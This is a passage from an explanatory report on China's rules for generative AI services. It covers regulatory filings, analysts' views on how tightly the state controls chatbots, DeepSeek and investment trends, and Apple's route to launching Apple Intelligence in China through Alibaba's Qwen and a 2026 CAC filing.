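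Singer and Sheehan find that control eased slightly in the two years before their July 2025 study. They suggest this is because a chatbot gives each answer to one person, while a social media post can reach millions, so a stray remark about Taiwan in a private chat is much less dangerous to the party than a viral post. They also read the rise in filings from 64 in 2023 to 238 in 2024 as a sign that officials had become more confident that they could control what the models produce. Both points are compatible with Chen's, since regulators can approve more chatbots because companies have learned to make them avoid forbidden subjects.

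Critics in July 2023 expected the rules to hold Chinese companies back. Heatherm Huang, co-founder of a Hong Kong technology company, told Ye they were like a speed limit on a race car. That prediction looked poor by early 2025, after DeepSeek, a little-known start-up linked to a hedge fund, released a model that Singer and Sheehan place at the global frontier. The rules may have delayed public releases without slowing research much, because the Interim Measures apply only once a company offers a service. DeepSeek's success shows that the rules did not keep Chinese companies from the frontier, but those companies might have done even better without them.

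Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter of 2025 from a year earlier. Singer and Sheehan list regulatory scrutiny among the causes, along with slow growth and geopolitical uncertainty, but there is no good way to separate the effects of the three.

They argue more broadly that the Chinese government loosens its control of technology when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. In 2025 they could not tell which it would do, because China's AI was strong but its economy was weak. By 2026 the government was doing some of both, with quicker filings in Beijing and a national campaign against offenders.

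### Apple's own filing

Apple later ran into the same problem as OpenCat. In mid-2024 it introduced Apple Intelligence, a set of features for writing, images and Siri, but could not offer them on iPhones in China. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, explains that China requires such services to use models from locally licensed companies. Chen more carefully describes a "de facto ban" on most foreign models, which results from several sets of rules together and not always from an explicit prohibition. Samsung had already adapted to these restrictions in January 2024, when it put Baidu's Ernie on its Galaxy S24 phones in China. Apple chose Alibaba's Qwen, and Baidu confirmed that it was also working with Apple.

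The CAC announced the filing of Apple Intelligence on 15 July 2026. *Apple Intelligence ofrecerá servicios de IA para móviles en China* (2026), a report on the state news portal China.org.cn, dates the filing to 8 July and names the applicant as Apple's technology company in Shanghai. Apple was one of seven applicants listed, along with Huawei, OPPO, Xiaomi and Samsung. The CAC's notice, which 新京报 reproduced in *网信部门发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026), cites the Interim Measures, so it is clear this time which rules applied.

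Apple made a national filing, although an app that only calls Qwen, a filed model, on Alibaba's servers would need just a local registration. The likely reason is that the notice covers services that run on the phone, and a phone maker that installs a model on its devices is supplying that model to users itself.

After the filing, Apple still needed network access permits from MIIT to add Qwen and another Alibaba model, Tongyi Wanxiang, to its iPhones. The ministry granted them in October, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). Apple had named the same ministry in its notice to OpenCat three years earlier, but these phone permits may not be the licence it had told app developers to get.

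Despite the wait, Apple's shipments in China rose 24.4% year on year in the quarter before the filing, even though rival phones already had AI assistants. China Daily's *Apple AI to intensify competition* (2026) reported that Apple then confirmed a launch in December 2026, with about 18 features in the first batch. Developers received a test version on 4 November. According to 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026), Siri can pass some requests to Qwen, which can also answer questions about photos and documents and write text. The test version did not include Apple's newest version of Siri. Five days later 第一财经, a Chinese business news outlet, reported that Apple had extended the filing to its tablets and laptops.
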